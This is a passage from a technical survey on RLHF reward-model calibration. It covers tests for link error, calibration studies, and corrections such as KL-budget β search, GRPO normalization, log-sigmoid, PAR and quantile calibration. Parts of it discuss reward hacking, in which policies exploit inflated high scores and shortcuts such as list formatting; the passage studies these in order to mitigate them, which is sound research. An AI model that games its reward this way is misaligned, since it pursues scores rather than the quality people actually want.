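| 4.0 | 188 | 94% | 94% | 2.75 |

The slope of the log-odds between gaps of 3 and 4 is 0.31, which looks like strong compression. But its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.47 to 1.09 and includes the logistic value of 1. Between gaps of 2 and 4, the slope is 0.51 with an interval from 0.16 to 0.86, so these data do support compression at large gaps. Slopes over short stretches are unreliable because an isotonic fit consists of flat steps and jumps. (The intervals treat the bins as fixed in advance.)

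Yamasaki uses isotonic regression to build a better predictor by alternately updating the link and the scores. In his simulations with a Cauchy link, updating the link once and keeping the original scores usually gave the best predictions on new pairs, and too many updates led to overfitting. Diagnosing link error requires only that first link update. The fitted probability can reach exactly 0 or 1 at the ends of the curve, which makes the log-odds infinite, so an auditor should use wide bins there.

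A better held-out fit from the isotonic curve does not prove that the link is wrong. Yamasaki also found improvements when data were scarce, and attributed them to overfitted Bradley–Terry scores with extreme gaps between them. Only the improvements with many players and many matches appeared to be specific to a wrong link.

### Testing additivity on triples

Unlike the first two methods, which rely on the reward model's scores, a third test needs only labels. It checks whether the log-odds of preferring C to A and E to C add up to the log-odds of preferring E to A, as Bradley–Terry requires. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) traces this property to I. J. Good's work in 1955. Each of the three pairs needs repeated labels, preferably from different people, because one person's repeated answers are not independent.

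Suppose 400 annotators label each pair, with these invented results:

| Pair | Wins | Losses | Log-odds | 1/wins + 1/losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C over A | 339 | 61 | 1.715 | 0.0193 |
| E over C | 335 | 65 | 1.640 | 0.0184 |
| E over A | 374 | 26 | 2.666 | 0.0411 |

The discrepancy is 1.715 + 1.640 − 2.666 = 0.69. The last column gives the estimated variance of each log-odds. These sum to 0.0788, so the standard error of the discrepancy is 0.28 and its 95% confidence interval is 0.14 to 1.24, which excludes zero. The discrepancy is positive because the direct comparison gives a smaller gap than the two shorter steps combined, as lapses or heavy-tailed noise would produce. A negative discrepancy would suggest light-tailed noise.

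The number of labels needed to detect the discrepancy depends heavily on the triple. The next table gives the number needed per pair for an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level.

| True link | Triple | Sum of the two steps | Direct comparison | Discrepancy | Labels per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse rate 10% | A, B, C | 1.77 | 1.68 | 0.09 | 16,000 |
| Lapse rate 10% | A, C, E | 3.36 | 2.65 | 0.71 | 490 |
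| Cauchy | A, B, C | 2.20 | 1.75 | 0.44 | 740 |
| Cauchy | A, C, E | 3.51 | 2.47 | 1.04 | 220 |
| Probit | A, B, C | 3.34 | 3.76 | −0.42 | 2,600 |
| Probit | A, C, E | 7.52 | 10.36 | −2.84 | 31,000 |

Wide triples are best for detecting heavy tails. For light tails, the widest triple has the largest discrepancy, but its direct comparison is so one-sided that it is almost impossible to measure. Even 31,000 labels would contain only about one win for A over E, too few for the normal approximation behind the table. If E wins all 400 of its comparisons with A, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that the log-odds are above 4.9, which is compatible with the 7.52 from the two shorter steps.

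Combining many triples gives a more powerful test. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, fit one score per item and sum the squared differences between the observed and fitted results over all pairs. In a simulation with 30 items, ten comparisons per pair and two inconsistent triples, their test detected the inconsistency 82% of the time. Testing each triple separately and counting the significant ones detected it 50% of the time, and the classical Kendall–Smith test, which counts cyclic triples, 8%. Their theory covers comparisons with a numerical margin, and they only discuss an extension to binary labels, so these figures are a rough guide for preference data.

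They also prove that the test has no power unless the data include all three pairs of some inconsistent triad. For a tree of comparisons, like the one in the order-reversal example, the statistic is exactly zero. So if every response in a dataset appears in only one comparison, the auditor has to collect new labels to run a triple test.

### What triples can identify

With enough triples of responses, preference labels can reveal the shape of the link. Suppose annotators prefer B to A and C to B at the same rate. If one link applies to every pair, the reward gap between A and C is exactly twice the gap between A and B, so the rate at which annotators prefer C to A is the link's value at twice the original gap. If they also prefer E to C at that rate, the rate for E over A is the link's value at four times the original gap.

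With the 10% lapse rate, the rates at one, two and four steps are 70.8%, 84.3% and 93.4%. A logistic link that gave 70.8% for one step would give 85.5% for two and 97.2% for four. Testing more responses, including some halfway between those already tested, fills in the rest of the curve.

Even then, the unit of reward remains unknown. Labels can show that E is four times as far from A as B is, but not the absolute size of the step from A to B, so a developer still has to choose β by some other standard.

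Triples also provide a check on the assumption of a single link. If the assumption holds, any two triples with the same preference rates for their shorter steps must have the same rate for the direct comparison. If the direct rates differ by more than sampling error, no single curve can correct the reward.

### Other causes of a bent curve

Errors in the scores can look like link error even if annotators follow Bradley–Terry exactly. Suppose true gaps are normally distributed with standard deviation 2, and the reward model adds an independent normal error with standard deviation 1 to each gap. Large predicted gaps then partly reflect this error, and the true gap is on average 0.8 times the predicted one. The slope of the observed log-odds against the predicted gap is about 0.7 near zero and approaches 0.8 at large gaps, so the curve looks almost like a pure scale error. If instead the scores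 are right for 95% of pairs and unrelated to quality for the other 5%, and those 5% are spread evenly over the bins, the curve is the same as for a 5% lapse rate. Neither problem affects the triple test, because it doesn't use the scores.

Overfitting inflates the fitted gaps, which also flattens the curve on new pairs. A sharp difference between the training and held-out curves suggests overfitting. The held-out set should contain new prompts, because responses to a training prompt may share features that the model has memorized.

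Pooling labels from careful and hurried annotators, or from groups with different values, bends the curve and breaks additivity. If the labels include annotator identities, an auditor can repeat both tests within each group. If additivity holds within groups but fails in the pooled data, that would suggest that mixing the groups caused the problem, and a single corrected link would then hide a real disagreement.

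The policy's responses may also differ from those in the comparison data. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared five reward models' scores with language models' ratings on Chatbot Arena. The reward models overrated certain language models, all of which had undergone preference optimization. For the most mismatched pair, Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO against GPT-4o-mini, the error in the predicted win rate, divided by the higher of the two models' expected win rates, ranged from 0.162 to 0.639 across the reward models.

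A constant bonus for one model's responses also distorts the reliability curve. If the overrated response has the higher score in half the pairs at each gap, the curve is an average of two shifted logistics, like the one from forced choices. The Arena comparison is imperfect because the ratings assume a logistic link and Zhu and colleagues used a different set of prompts. A more direct check is to collect new comparisons between the trained policy's responses and replot the curve.

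### Published calibration results

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) reported an early, favourable result in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They plotted the accuracy of Anthropic's reward models against the score gap, alongside the logistic curve, and held out 35% of the data to get better statistics. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated. Those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly under-confident, as annotators preferred the higher-scoring response more often than predicted.

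This is evidence against a large link error over the range of score gaps that Bai and colleagues plotted, but it provides little evidence about near-certain preferences or the best responses. The reward model's accuracy fell when both responses in a pair had high scores. Bai and colleagues gave three possible reasons: good responses are harder to tell apart, the training data contain few of them, and their scores are close together. They still followed earlier work in using the raw score as the reward, but wrote that there was "no good reason" to do so.

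They also trained separate reward models on two halves of the data, optimized a policy against one and scored it with the other. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used to optimize the policy gave higher scores. This method can reveal overfitting to one half of the data but not link error, since both models learned from the same annotators with the same assumed link and would share its distortion.

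A more recent study, *Calibrated Preference Learning*, calculated the ECE of Bradley–Terry reward models on RewardBench2, using ten equal-width bins for the probability that each of four responses is the correct one. Better-calibrated models tended to score higher on the benchmark. This correlation was strongest in the categories for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. The paper suggests treating an ECE above 0.1 on pairs as clearly poor calibration. Both distortions in the reliability table have an ECE well below that threshold.

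The study relies on benchmark answers instead of annotators' votes, and it may also have miscalculated the predicted probabilities. Its appendix gives the predicted probability as a response's score divided by the sum of the four scores, but Bradley–Terry uses the exponentials of the scores. If the study used the formula as printed, it did not measure Bradley–Terry calibration.

Good calibration is not sufficient either. A model that gives all four responses the same score predicts 25% for each and has an ECE of zero, but cannot tell them apart.

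### Predicting human gain from repeated ratings

Instead of diagnosing the link, an auditor can predict how much optimizing the score would improve quality as people rate it. Choi and colleagues do this with PACE, a method that needs a fixed pool of responses with at least two human ratings each. If J is the human rating, r the reward model's score and d the KL divergence from the original pool, their forecast for exponential tilting is

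gain ≈ A√d + Bd, with A = √2 Cov(J, r)/sd(r).

The first term is the correlation formula for small KL budgets from the section on the KL-regularized policy. The second corrects for curvature:

B = κ(J, r, r)/Var(r) − 2 Cov(J, r) κ(r, r, r)/(3 Var(r)²),

where κ is the average product of three deviations from the mean. A negative B means that the gain from further optimization is starting to level off.

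Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of the responses in each dataset and predicted the gain on the other 70%. The table gives the average errors at d = 0.10, in each dataset's own rating units.

| Dataset | Actual gain | Error with A only | Error with A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, one human rater as the score | 0.215 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| SummEval, GPT-4o as the score | 0.068 | 0.017 | 0.012 |
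| WMT translation ratings | 0.852 | 0.130 | 0.085 |
| OpenMEVA story ratings | 0.333 | 0.016 | 0.015 |

An isotonic regression of ratings on scores predicted the gains about as well. It also shows directly where the score is compressed or stretched, which is useful for auditing link error. However, it requires treating the rating scale as the true reward, an assumption that pairwise labels don't require.

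PACE cannot detect a scale error, because multiplying the score by a positive constant changes neither A nor B. It also changes little under moderate shape errors when the divergence is small. In the running example, the forecast gain at d = 0.10 is 0.497 for the true reward and 0.492 for the lapse distortion. A good forecast therefore means the score is useful at a given KL divergence, but it does not show which β would produce that divergence.

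The forecasts are also limited to weak optimization. Choi and colleagues checked them only up to d = 0.10. The correct policy in the running example has a divergence of 0.72, and even best-of-2 usually exceeds 0.10. In a test with real DPO training, at an average divergence of about 0.04, the measured gain was 0.021, half the 0.042 that ideal tilting would have achieved. A second reward model supplied the quality scores, so the test did not measure gain as judged by humans.

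The method requires little extra labelling if ratings already exist. Adding a second rating to 300 responses takes 300 more judgements, and developers can reuse the ratings for other reward models on the same responses. Choi and colleagues have not tested the method on pairwise preferences, which make up most reward-model data.

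## Correcting the reward or the KL coefficient after the fit

A developer who finds link error can often keep the reward model and correct its scores or the KL coefficient β. The corrections below never reverse the order of two responses to a prompt, so they cannot fix a pair that the model ranks in the wrong order. They differ in how they change the scale and shape of the scores.

The fitted rewards in the running example again come from comparisons with A.

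### Choosing β to meet a KL budget

A KL budget corrects scale error without measuring it. Kallus searches for the β at which the average divergence on held-out prompts equals the budget κ. The search needs prompts but no labels, and a developer can run it before training:

1. For each prompt, draw N responses from the reference policy and score them.
2. For a trial β, give each response a weight proportional to exp(r̂/β), scaled so that the weights w_i add up to 1.
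3. Estimate the divergence on that prompt as Σ w_i log(N w_i), and average over prompts.
4. Raise β if the average is above κ, lower it if the average is below, and repeat.

The search is simple because the divergence always falls as β rises. For the probit distortion and a budget of 0.72, β = 2 gives a divergence of 1.43 and β = 4 gives 0.28, so the answer lies between them. The midpoint, β = 3, gives 0.57, and the next trial, β = 2.5, gives 0.88. The search settles at β = 2.72. The estimate in step 3 cannot exceed log N, which is 4.6 for 100 responses, so it is unreliable for budgets near that limit.

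Kallus proves that the resulting error in the policy shrinks roughly as 1/√m, where m is the number of held-out prompts. The bound is looser when the fitted rewards barely vary under the reference policy.

A coefficient found this way is only valid for one reward model. The coefficient that meets the budget is 2.72 for the probit distortion and 0.647 for the lapse distortion. Using 2.72 with the lapse distortion would give a divergence of only 0.05, and using 0.647 with the probit distortion would give 3.83, with E making up 99% of the output. A developer should therefore repeat the search every time they retrain the reward model.

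Choosing the budget still requires judgement. In the example, 0.72 is correct only because we know the true reward and have fixed its coefficient at 1.

A developer can also adjust a trained policy's divergence from the reference policy without retraining. Raising the trained policy's probabilities to the power a, multiplying them by the reference policy's probabilities to the power 1 − a, and normalizing gives the policy for a coefficient of β/a. With a = 0.37, the probit policy trained at β = 1 becomes the one for 2.72. For language models, Kallus approximates this by combining the two models' next-token scores (logits) with weights a and 1 − a. The approximation ignores how each token affects the total weight of its possible continuations, so it works best when the two models are close.

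### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every reward by one constant T, chosen to minimize the Bradley–Terry loss on held-out pairs. It corrects the inflated gaps that overfitting produces, and any rescaling that developers applied after the fit.

Temperature scaling does not correct the scale error that comes from a wrong link. With enough labels, the original fit already has the scale that minimizes the loss used to choose the temperature T, so the best T on new pairs of the same kinds is 1. When the labels follow a probit link and annotators compare all pairs equally often, the fitted rewards are about 1.8 times the true ones, and temperature scaling leaves them unchanged.

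### Dividing by the standard deviation

Dividing all rewards by their standard deviation under the reference policy removes differences in unit between reward models. The same β then gives roughly the same divergence across reward models when the policy stays close to the reference, because the divergence is about Var(r̂)/(2β²). Under stronger optimization, the divergence also depends on the shape of the reward distribution. In the running example, after this division, β = 0.95 gives a divergence of 0.72 with the true reward, 1.16 with the probit distortion, and 0.54 with the lapse distortion.

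Some algorithms divide separately for each prompt. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) draws a group of responses to a prompt and trains on the advantage of each one, which is

(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

The formula removes any scale error, including one that differs between prompts. For example, it would correct for annotators who are more consistent on mathematics prompts than on others.

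But it also removes real differences in stakes. The two prompts in the section on the KL-regularized policy have the same reference probabilities, but true rewards range from 0 to 4 on one and from 0 to 1 on the other. Dividing each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation makes the two sets identical, even if the reward model is perfect. At the correct average divergence of 0.38, both prompts then get 0.38 instead of 0.72 and 0.04.

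The regularized objective falls from 1.68 to 1.63 on the high-stakes prompt and from 0.29 to 0.12 on the low-stakes prompt, where it ends up below the reference policy's 0.26. The mean true reward over the two prompts falls from 1.37 to 1.26 at the same average divergence. The developer cannot tell from the scores whether a wide spread reflects high stakes or consistent annotators, and so needs outside evidence, such as repeated labels or a judgement about which prompts matter.

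This calculation uses a fixed standard deviation for each prompt. GRPO recalculates it from the current policy's responses, so the effective β also changes during training. When a group's scores are almost equal, dividing by their standard deviation magnifies any noise in the differences between them.

Small groups lose even more information. *AUTORULE* (Wang and Xiong, 2025), which adds rewards for following automatically extracted rules, trained with two responses per prompt. Their advantages are always 1 and −1, or 0.71 and −0.71 if the standard deviation divides by n − 1. The size of the gap between the two rewards has no effect, so normalization removes any order-preserving distortion of the total reward, along with all information about magnitude.

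Normalizing the total reward does not balance its components, however. Wang and Xiong multiplied their rule-based reward by 10 and subtracted 7.5 to match the magnitude of the learned reward. The subtraction cancels in GRPO, but the multiplication sets the weight of the rule-based reward relative to the learned one.

### The log-sigmoid transform

Bounded transforms limit the influence of very high scores. An influential early version comes from Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They call a response good if annotators would prefer it to a chosen reference response, and aim for the policy

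π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × P(y is good)^(1/β).

This is exponential tilting with log P(y is good) as the reward. Under Bradley–Terry, that reward is

u(y) = log σ(r̂(y) − r̂_0),

where r̂_0 is the reference response's score. The transformed reward rises almost one for one with the score well below r̂_0 and levels off at zero above it. At β = 1, raising the preference rate over the reference response from 99% to 99.9% therefore multiplies a response's odds by only 1.01, instead of 10 with the raw reward.

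The transform also corrects for the wrong link in the special case where annotators compared every response with the reference response. Then σ(r̂(y) − r̂_0) equals the true preference rate F(Δ) for any link F, so the policy meets Wang and colleagues' goal even though Bradley–Terry is false. The transformed reward still differs from the true reward, because log F(Δ) flattens as Δ grows.

The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They used half of each dataset to train a 220-million-parameter reward model and the other half to train a small PaLM 2 policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO). For harmlessness, the reference response was a variation on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they estimated the 85th percentile of the scores on each prompt, using 64 sampled responses per training prompt and assuming a normal distribution.

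At every KL divergence tested, the transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw one, as judged by both a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2 model. Policies trained with the transformed reward also relied less on shortcuts such as formatting answers as lists or advising users to see a professional. Because the comparison covers many values of β, a scale error alone cannot explain the gain. But win rates depend only on which response the judge ranks higher, so they do not show that the transform brought the rewards closer to people's true reward differences.

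Both parts of the transform were necessary. Subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected, since the subtraction does not change the optimum. Applying the log-sigmoid with a reference score of zero for every prompt made results worse. Comparisons do not determine each prompt's zero point, so a fixed threshold can be far too high on one prompt and far too low on another.

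The transformed reward also needs a smaller KL coefficient to reach the same divergence, because it stops rewarding further improvement once responses are good enough. Converted from the paper's parameterization, the coefficients for helpfulness ranged from 0.09 to 0.29 with the raw reward and from 0.02 to 0.14 with the transformed one. For harmlessness, they ranged from 0.20 to 0.47 and from 0.03 to 0.29, respectively. A developer who adds the transform but keeps the old β will get a policy closer to the reference than before.

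The transform is also useful when developers add rewards. The sum of two log-probabilities is the log of their product, so it measures the chance that a response is good in both respects, if the two judgements are independent. In the earlier example with helpfulness and safety rewards, the probit link gave the risky response the highest raw sum. With the common baseline as the reference, the transformed sum ranks the balanced response first, the brief one second and the risky one last under both the probit and Cauchy links. The true sums put the risky response second. The order differs because the transformed sum is a different objective, which penalizes any serious weakness.

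### Preference As Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, drop the logarithm. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), is unrelated to the 2023 paper with a similar title. It uses

σ(r̂(y) − r̂_0),

averaged over one or more responses drawn from the reference policy. The result lies between 0 and 1, and it changes fastest when the response is about as good as the reference. With many reference responses, it is the predicted win rate against the reference policy. PAR then optimizes the same kind of objective as IPO, but through a separate reward model.

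The main experiment trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 UltraFeedback examples. The reward model had a pairwise accuracy of about 70%, and the KL coefficient was 0.005. The table gives results after one epoch. DeepSeek-V3 judged the win rates, which are against the model before PPO and adjusted for length. Before PPO, the model scored 4.56 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation.

| Reward in training | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | MT-Bench score |
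|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Running mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation from the running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid, 85th percentile | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Rescaled to 0–1 by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that rewards should be bounded, and should rise quickly at first and then level off. Their results also support a simpler explanation, that the methods help by raising the effective β. Min-max rescaling achieved most of the gain, even though it is linear at any given moment and so changes the effective β without flattening high scores. All the methods in the table used the same small KL coefficient, which favours those that shrink the reward. In a separate test with the raw reward, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate. A comparison at equal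 KL divergence, like that of Wang and colleagues, would have separated the two explanations.

There is some evidence that the shape matters too. When training continued for a second epoch, win rates declined with minimum–maximum scaling but stayed high with PAR. PAR's predicted preference at first agreed with the win rate according to DeepSeek-V3, but the relationship weakened once the predicted preference passed about 0.8. The raw reward therefore became unreliable well before predicted preferences were near-certain. A predicted preference of 0.8 corresponds to a raw reward 1.4 above the reference. Raising it to 0.99 adds another 3.2 to the raw reward but only 0.19 to the PAR reward.

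In further tests on HH-RLHF, PAR helped less with GRPO than with PPO. With PPO, training on the raw reward collapsed for Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, while training with PAR remained stable. With GRPO on Qwen3-4B-Base, the final win rate was about 84% with the raw reward and 81% with PAR. Fu and colleagues attribute the difference between algorithms to the critic, a network that PPO trains to predict rewards and that GRPO does not use. Large rewards make the critic's predictions unstable. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards may also contribute, because it already removes the change of scale that PAR makes.

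### Quantile calibration

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, replace each score with its rank among responses from the reference policy. The calibrated reward of y is

C(y) = P(r̂(z) < r̂(y)) + ½ P(r̂(z) = r̂(y)),

with z drawn from the reference policy. Any strictly increasing distortion leaves it unchanged, so it removes both the scale and the shape error that a monotone link error causes. For A to E, it is 0.20, 0.55, 0.80, 0.94 and 0.99, whichever of the three rewards the developer starts from.

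A KL coefficient chosen for one reward model can then be used with another. If rewards are continuous, the KL divergence depends only on β. It is 0.65 at β = 0.2 and 1.30 at β = 0.1 on every prompt.

The developer scores K responses per prompt and computes the fraction that the new response beats. The largest error in this fraction over all responses is at most √(log(2/δ)/(2K)) with probability at least 1 − δ. For the 100 responses per prompt that Balashankar and colleagues used, this bound is 0.14 with 95% confidence. The scoring took about 29% of total training time. The sample also cannot distinguish between responses that beat all 100, which limits the method under strong optimization.

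As evidence that calibration is needed, they scored 100 responses to each of ten helpfulness prompts and plotted the scores against their ranks. For most prompts, the curve departed from a straight line, by varying amounts. They call this miscalibration, but in a different sense from the one a reliability curve measures. Even a perfect reward model would depart from the line unless true quality were uniformly distributed. The plot shows that the distribution of scores varies between prompts, so training with the same β optimizes some prompts harder than others.

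On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, policies trained on the calibrated reward achieved better win rates at a given divergence than IPO and two methods that imitate best-of-n. On Reddit summarization, they did about as well as those methods. They also roughly matched GRPO. The win rates come from a larger reward model that agreed with human preferences on about 77% of pairs.

The paper also reports that calibration made reward models more accurate on pairs designed to mislead them with a particular phrase. Calibration cannot reverse the order of two responses to the same prompt, so this gain must come from ties or from differences in how the researchers trained or tested the models.

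### The disagreement over capping high scores

The next table compares the methods on the running example, with β set in each case to give a divergence of 0.72. The log-sigmoid transform uses the 85th percentile, which is C, and PAR averages over the whole reference policy. Each cell gives the required β, followed by the mean true reward.

| Starting reward | No transform | Log-sigmoid | PAR | Quantile |
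|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1.00; 2.40 | 0.47; 2.36 | 0.15; 2.38 | 0.18; 2.34 |
| Probit distortion | 2.72; 2.38 | 0.95; 2.31 | 0.18; 2.36 | 0.18; 2.34 |
| Lapse distortion | 0.65; 2.38 | 0.35; 2.34 | 0.12; 2.37 | 0.18; 2.34 |

The transforms make the right β depend less on the link, but all of them lower the mean true reward. They flatten the top of the scale, where D and E already differ too little in the lapse case. Under probit, they overcorrect the stretching.

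The loss grows when one response is exceptional. In the earlier example with true rewards of 0, 4 and 10 and a budget of 1, applying the log-sigmoid transform to the true reward lowers the mean from 4.09 to 3.20 and the best response's share from 31% to 7%. Quantile calibration gives 3.29 and 9%, and PAR gives 3.34 and 10%, the same as IPO.

The argument for capping is that high scores are often wrong. Suppose the reference policy in the running example produces A 39% of the time instead of 40%, and the other 1% of its output is worthless responses with a true reward of 0. The reward model scores A to E correctly but gives the worthless responses an 8. With the raw reward and a budget of 0.72, the worthless responses make up 24% of the output and the mean true reward is 1.29. With the log-sigmoid transform, they make up 7% and the mean is 2.17.

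In this example, capping makes the result 0.04 worse when the scores are accurate and 0.88 better when one response in a hundred has a badly inflated score. Whether capping helps overall depends on how often scores are inflated, which a developer can check by collecting new labels for the highest-scoring responses. Capping is sensible where high scores are unreliable, as Fu and colleagues found above 0.8. It is harder to justify for prompts on which the reward model reliably separates good answers from excellent ones. Fu and colleagues also report that PAR does little to raise the best win rate reached during training and mainly makes it easier to stop at a good point.

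### Inverting the distortion curve

If an auditor has estimated the true link F, for instance from triples of responses, the fitted rewards can be converted back into true ones. For a response whose fitted score is d above a common comparison response, the true difference is

Δ = F⁻¹(σ(d)).

This is the only correction here that aims to restore the true shape. With a 10% lapse rate, E has a fitted score of 2.65, and the calculation takes three steps:

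1. The predicted preference rate for E over A is σ(2.65) = 0.934.
2. Removing the random answers gives (0.934 − 0.05)/0.9 = 0.982.
3. The log-odds of 0.982 are 4.0, the true reward.

The correction multiplies a small error in the fitted score by about 1/g′(Δ), where g′ is the slope of the distortion curve. The multiplier is 1.2 for B, 1.4 for C, 2.1 for D and 3.9 for E. If E's fitted score were 2.50 instead of 2.65, its corrected reward would be 3.5, and if it were 2.80, 4.8. A score above 2.94, the ceiling for this lapse rate, has no inverse. With 100 comparisons of E and A, the estimate reaches or exceeds the ceiling in 34% of datasets.

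Errors in the estimated curve matter just as much. If the auditor estimates the lapse rate at 8%, E's corrected reward is 3.5. At 12% it is 5.0, and at 14% E has no corrected reward. A cautious auditor would cap the corrected values, which again discards differences among the best responses.

Inversion is much more stable for light-tailed noise. Under probit, the slope at E is 4.2, so an error of 0.5 in the fitted reward shrinks to about 0.12. But the curve is hard to estimate in this case, because annotators almost never prefer A to E.

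The formula also requires that annotators compared every response with the same reference response. If they instead compare all pairs equally often and their choices follow a probit model, the fitted rewards are already nearly proportional to the true ones. Applying the inverse then gives 0, 1.04, 1.91, 2.59 and 3.14, which distorts the relative spacing of rewards that were wrong mainly in scale. For a mixed set of comparisons, refitting the reward model with the estimated link is safer.

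### Matching corrections to symptoms

| Symptom | Likely error | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| The policy moves much too far from the reference, or too little, on all prompts | Scale | Choose β to meet a KL budget |
| Log-odds on held-out pairs are a constant multiple of the predicted gaps | Scale, from overfitting or later rescaling | Temperature scaling |
| The divergence varies widely between prompts with similar stakes | Scale that differs by prompt | Per-prompt standard deviation or quantile calibration |
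| Triples of responses fail additivity in a consistent direction | Shape | Invert the curve if all comparisons share one response; otherwise refit |
| The best responses have almost equal scores, although annotators can tell them apart | Shape, from lapses or heavy-tailed noise | Compare those responses directly; inversion magnifies errors |
| One reward dominates a sum of several | Scale or shape in one of them | Log-sigmoid transform before adding, if a response should be good in every respect |
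| Scores keep rising while judged quality falls | Order, among high scores | New comparisons of high-scoring responses; log-sigmoid or PAR limits the damage meanwhile |

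## Training without assuming the link

The corrections in the previous section apply to a reward model already trained with the wrong link. A developer can instead train without assuming a particular link. Most methods that do this train the policy directly on comparisons, as DPO does, without a reward model.

### The single-index formulation

Kallus considers the policy π* that earns the highest mean true reward within a KL budget. This policy is an exponential tilt of the reference policy for some coefficient β, so the true reward is

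r(y) = βh(y) + constant, where h(y) = log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)).

The constant depends only on the prompt and cancels when annotators compare two responses. If F is the true link, they prefer y to y′ with probability

F(r(y) − r(y′)) = F(βt) = Ψ(t), where t = h(y) − h(y′).

Ψ is the true link F with its input multiplied by β, so Ψ(t) = F(βt). Since F is unknown anyway, a developer can treat Ψ as unknown without losing anything further, and no longer needs β during the fit. Statisticians call this a single-index model, because the prompt and the two responses affect the label only through one number, the gap t. DPO follows the same derivation but sets Ψ(t) = σ(βt).

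In the running example, the optimal policy's gap between E and A is 4 at β = 1 and 2 at β = 2. When Ψ is free, both policies fit the labels equally well, so the developer has to choose β after training, using the budget search from the previous section.

The formulation assumes that the policy class contains π*. If the network cannot represent π*, preferences still depend on the true gap t, but no available policy has those gaps. In that case, Kallus expects each of his three learners to approach its own best approximation, but he proves no guarantee.

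### When the labels determine the policy

A free link can hide a shape error. Suppose annotators compare all ten pairs in the running example and answer at random 10% of the time. The true rewards fit every preference rate, but so do the distorted rewards 0, 0.89, 1.68, 2.28 and 2.65 if the link rises in steps:

| True reward difference | Gaps between distorted rewards | Preference rate |
|---|---|---|
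| 1 | 0.37 to 0.89 | 70.8% |
| 2 | 0.97 to 1.68 | 84.3% |
| 3 | 1.76 to 2.28 | 90.7% |
| 4 | 2.65 | 93.4% |

The ranges in the second column do not overlap, so a non-decreasing link can match all ten rates exactly. Requiring a strictly increasing link would rule out the distorted rewards in principle, because equal rates would then mean equal gaps. But a strictly increasing link with almost flat steps can match the rates so closely that a finite dataset would not reveal the difference.

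Adding a sixth response with a true reward of 2.8 shows that no non-decreasing link fits the distorted rewards. Annotators prefer E to this response 74% of the time, and the distorted rewards put the two 0.47 apart. A and B are further apart, at 0.89, but their preference rate is only 71%. A non-decreasing link cannot give a wider gap a lower preference rate.

Kallus's general identification condition on the data is that any other policy in the class that fits as well as π* under some monotone link must have scores h that differ from those of π* only by a factor shared across all prompts and a constant for each prompt. He proves that this holds if, for every gap u within the policy's range and every small gap v, some prompt has three responses separated by gaps of u and v, and the data source can produce all three pairs. A function m that converts the other policy's gaps into those of π*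 must then satisfy m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v). This is Cauchy's functional equation again, so m must be a straight line.

Without such triples, a model can fit the preference data perfectly and still produce the wrong policy, and more labels of the same kind do not help. If each prompt has only two possible responses, there are no triples. If annotators compare every response with one baseline, any rewards that rank the responses correctly will fit the data, because the link can take whatever shape is needed. Drawing both responses independently from the reference policy avoids the problem with a single baseline.

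The condition also assumes one link for all prompts. Kallus discusses a weaker assumption, under which each pair may have its own link as long as the better response wins more than half the time. We can then learn from the labels only which response is better. That is enough to recover a linear reward function up to scale, but generally not enough to recover the reward gaps between responses when the function is more flexible.

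### Three learners

Profiled semiparametric preference optimization (PSPO) fits a link and a policy together by maximum likelihood. In practice it alternates between them:

1. Calculate the gap t for every labelled pair under the current policy.
2. Sort the pairs by t and fit a non-decreasing curve to the labels with isotonic regression.
3. Hold the curve fixed and take several gradient steps on the policy, using the curve where DPO uses the logistic function.
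4. Refit the curve and repeat.

The flat steps of an isotonic curve give little useful gradient, and the loss surface can be rough. Kallus proves that PSPO approaches the optimal policy as the number of labels grows, but does not show how fast.

Orthogonalized semiparametric preference optimization (OSPO) replaces the isotonic curve with a smooth regression. For a pair with gap u, it estimates the preference probability from the labels of other pairs with similar gaps:

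ĝ(u) = Σ K((u − t_j)/b) z_j / Σ K((u − t_j)/b).

Here z_j is 1 if annotators preferred the first response in pair j and 0 otherwise, K is a bell-shaped weight, and b controls how far the averaging extends. Training maximizes the likelihood of the labels under these estimates. "Orthogonalized" means small errors in the regression have only a second-order effect on the learned policy.

The regression curve can rise or fall, so flipping the sign of every gap leaves the loss unchanged. The optimizer could therefore return a policy that favors the worst responses. After training, Kallus checks whether the gaps correlate positively with the labels and flips their signs if they do not.

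The third method, ranking semiparametric preference optimization (RSPO), needs no estimate of the link. Let s_i be the policy's gap in comparison i, measured from the rejected response to the preferred one, so that s_i is negative when the label contradicts the policy. With a symmetric link, RSPO looks for the policy that most often satisfies

s_i + s_j > 0

across all pairs of comparisons. A label that contradicts the policy on a narrow gap does little damage, because most other comparisons have wider gaps that outweigh it. A contradiction on a wide gap breaks many of these inequalities. RSPO can therefore learn about the relative sizes of gaps from rankings alone.

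Counting inequalities gives no gradient, so Kallus implements RSPO as pairs-of-pairs DPO (PoP-DPO), which minimizes the average of log(1 + exp(−s_i − s_j)) over pairs of comparisons i and j. A batch of B comparisons provides B² terms. Ordinary DPO at β = 1 minimizes the average of log(1 + exp(−s_i)) over single comparisons.

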